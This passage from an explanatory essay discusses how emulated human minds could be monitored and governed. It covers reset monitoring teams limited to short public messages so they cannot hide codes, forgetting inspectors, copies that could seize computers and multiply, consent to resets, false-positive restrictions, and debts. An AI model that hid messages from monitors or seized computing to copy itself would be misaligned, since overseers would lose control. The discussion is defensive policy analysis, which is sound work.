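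Resets could also make inspections less intrusive. Shulman imagines two countries that distrust each other but want to ban a dangerous technology. Each would contribute copies to joint monitoring teams, protected from tampering by a program that anyone could read. The monitors could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide codes in them. They would also be regularly reset to an earlier saved state, so they could not carry secrets home. Because they would come from rival groups, they would be less likely to share loyalties and blind spots. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a similar digital inspector for private computers that would report whether it had found a crime and then forget everything else.

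Salamon warns that edited brains could become "inhuman fast", so changes to a copy's mind would need their own checks. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers adjusting emulations' motives with the digital equivalent of drugs, and trying each enhancement on a few emulations so that unenhanced ones can study the results before others receive it. Bostrom and Shulman add that a copy's earlier saved state could approve or veto later changes. The paramedic's copy from the first day would be well placed to notice that a later version had become callous, but it would be a poor judge of anything the paramedic had never understood, and a cleverer version might persuade it to change its mind.

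Checks on a copy don't help if someone can steal it. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that the danger depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can protect their computing time, but is more likely to upset the balance of power between countries if computing time is easy to steal. This is presumably because a group of copies could seize computers, run more copies of itself and seize still more. Sharing research methods openly would make emulation safer if the computers were secure, but might make it more dangerous if they were not.

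Eckersley and Sandberg also thought that emulation would be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. That advice is harder to follow now because computers have become much faster since 2014, and nobody is close to scanning a whole human brain in enough detail to emulate it.

### Privacy, consent and punishment without an offence

Few people would agree to be checked with the tools that would work best on copies. Linssen and Koene point out that all of an emulation's brain activity would be easy to record, so outsiders could read its memories and mental states more easily than a living person's. An employer could find out that the paramedic's copy was angry with a patient even if it had been perfectly polite.

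Other people would lose privacy too. Feygin and colleagues say that a volunteer's close relatives would be exposed, and that researchers should consider asking for their consent. The paramedic's memories include arguments with her husband and the medical secrets of thousands of patients, and nobody could ask most of those patients for consent. An inspector that forgets what it has seen would reduce the harm, provided everyone could verify that it forgets.

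Consent is central to Shulman's plan for deleting copies, but a copy that agrees in the morning may change its mind by the evening, and it might have had little choice when it agreed. Bostrom and Shulman argue that informed consent can't reliably protect even digital minds as capable as human adults. Someone could engineer a mind to agree, or one unusually compliant person could make enough copies of themselves to form "an enormous exploited underclass". A copy's willingness to be reset should therefore not be enough to make resetting it acceptable.

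*Can software suffer?* (2014), an article about Sandberg's work on the ethics of emulation, raises the question of what it means to end one copy while others are running. If each copy can suffer and has its own interests, ending one may be a serious wrong even though the paramedic's character survives in the rest. If copies feel nothing, most of these objections no longer hold, except those made on behalf of relatives and patients. Sandberg told Gizmodo that an emulation might have rights but have an existence not worth experiencing, or be unable to express its wishes. A supervisor who sees only good behaviour could miss either problem.

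Tests that predict harm would also lead operators to restrict copies that have done nothing wrong. Suppose operators test one copy each of 100,000 people, and 100 of those copies would do something terrible. The test flags 99% of the dangerous copies and 1% of the others. It will flag 99 dangerous copies and 999 harmless ones, so about 91% of the restricted copies will be harmless. If the paramedic's copy is among the 999, the mistake will affect all of its duplicates.

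We sometimes restrict people who have committed no offence, for example when they have a dangerous infection. Quarantine is easier to defend when it is short and the public looks after the people in it. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that society may owe compensation to AI systems it restricts for public safety. Society could save their states and benefit them later, when strict measures are no longer necessary. Storing a copy would be better than deleting it, but a copy of the paramedic that spent thirty years in storage would still have lost its life with her husband.

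### The original's debts and offences

Suppose the paramedic owed a bank $30,000 when she died. Her copy remembers borrowing the money and is as conscientious as she was, so it may feel that it should repay the debt. That feeling doesn't settle whether it has to, and people disagree even about a simpler case.

Hamm (2023), in *When the brain leaves the body, does identity move with it?*, reports on a study led by the psychologist John Protzko. The researchers told participants about people with debts or other obligations who died suddenly, but whose brains surgeons saved by transplanting them into new bodies. About a third of participants thought the obligations stayed with the old body, and about as many thought they went with the mind. The rest, called "splitters" by the researchers, divided the obligations between the two. Accountants, lawyers and bankers were more likely than other people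 to say that an obligation stays with the body, although Protzko had expected the opposite.

The study shows that courts could not rely on common sense alone. But a transplanted brain is a single, original organ, while a scan can produce any number of copies, and the original person may still be alive. People who think a debt follows a transplanted brain might not think it follows a program.

If debts never passed to copies, people could escape them by having a destructive scan and leaving an empty estate. But if every copy owed the full amount, ten copies of the paramedic would owe $300,000 between them for a $30,000 debt. It would make more sense for the bank to recover the $30,000 once, first from her estate and then perhaps from copies that had received her property. If her house went to her heirs and the copy started with nothing, the copy would have a good case for owing nothing.

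Contracts raise the same issue. Feygin and colleagues ask whether an emulation would have to carry out a contract its original signed with the researchers. The paramedic might have promised that her copy would work nights for five years. She could promise her own labour, but it's much less clear that she could promise someone else's, even someone who remembers signing.

Offences differ from debts because they are also evidence about character. If the paramedic once hit a patient, it may be wrong to imprison her copy for it, especially if she has already served a sentence. But an accurate copy would have the same temper, so the ambulance service would have good reason to check her record before giving it a job. Her good record should count too, but only to the extent that the copy is accurate. A licensing board therefore needs to know how accurate the copy is, although a bank deciding who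 owes it money does not.

### What even a perfect copy would need

Some checks are meant to find copying errors. Others would be necessary even if the copy were perfect, because its position would differ from the original's.

| Check | Would a perfect copy need it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with records of the original | No, if people knew it was perfect | There would be no differences to find |
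| Liability for defects in the copying | No | There would be no defects |
| Penalties that matter to someone with backups | Yes | Deletion may cost the copy only an hour |
| Reviewers copied from different people | Yes | Perfect duplicates share every blind spot |
| Limits on numbers and speed | Yes | One person could do the work of thousands |
| Protection against theft and editing | Yes | A good character is no defence against either |
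| Repeated tests over time | Yes | A new life can change the copy |

Nobody could know that a copy was perfect without testing it, so early copies would need every check in the table. Linssen and Koene suggest a legal minimum for fidelity, and say that an operator could be liable for damaging a copy by running it at too low a fidelity. Such a minimum would protect the copy as well as the public. If the paramedic's copy became violent because engineers had left out a neuromodulator, it would be strange to blame the copy and not the engineers.

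Choosing a good person to copy becomes more useful as copying improves, whereas most checks become less useful. Months of observing a kind volunteer would be wasted if the scan lost whatever made the volunteer kind. A perfect copy of a cruel person would also be more dangerous than a poor copy that had lost the cruelty.

The case for using the same checks as for people is strongest when a copy lives under human limits. Suppose the paramedic has only one copy, which runs at human speed and has no backup. Once it had passed its tests, the ambulance service could supervise it much as it supervised her, with extra protection against hackers. But without a backup, the copy would be as easy to kill as she was. Refusing it one to keep it afraid of death would be rather like refusing a person medical treatment to keep them well behaved.
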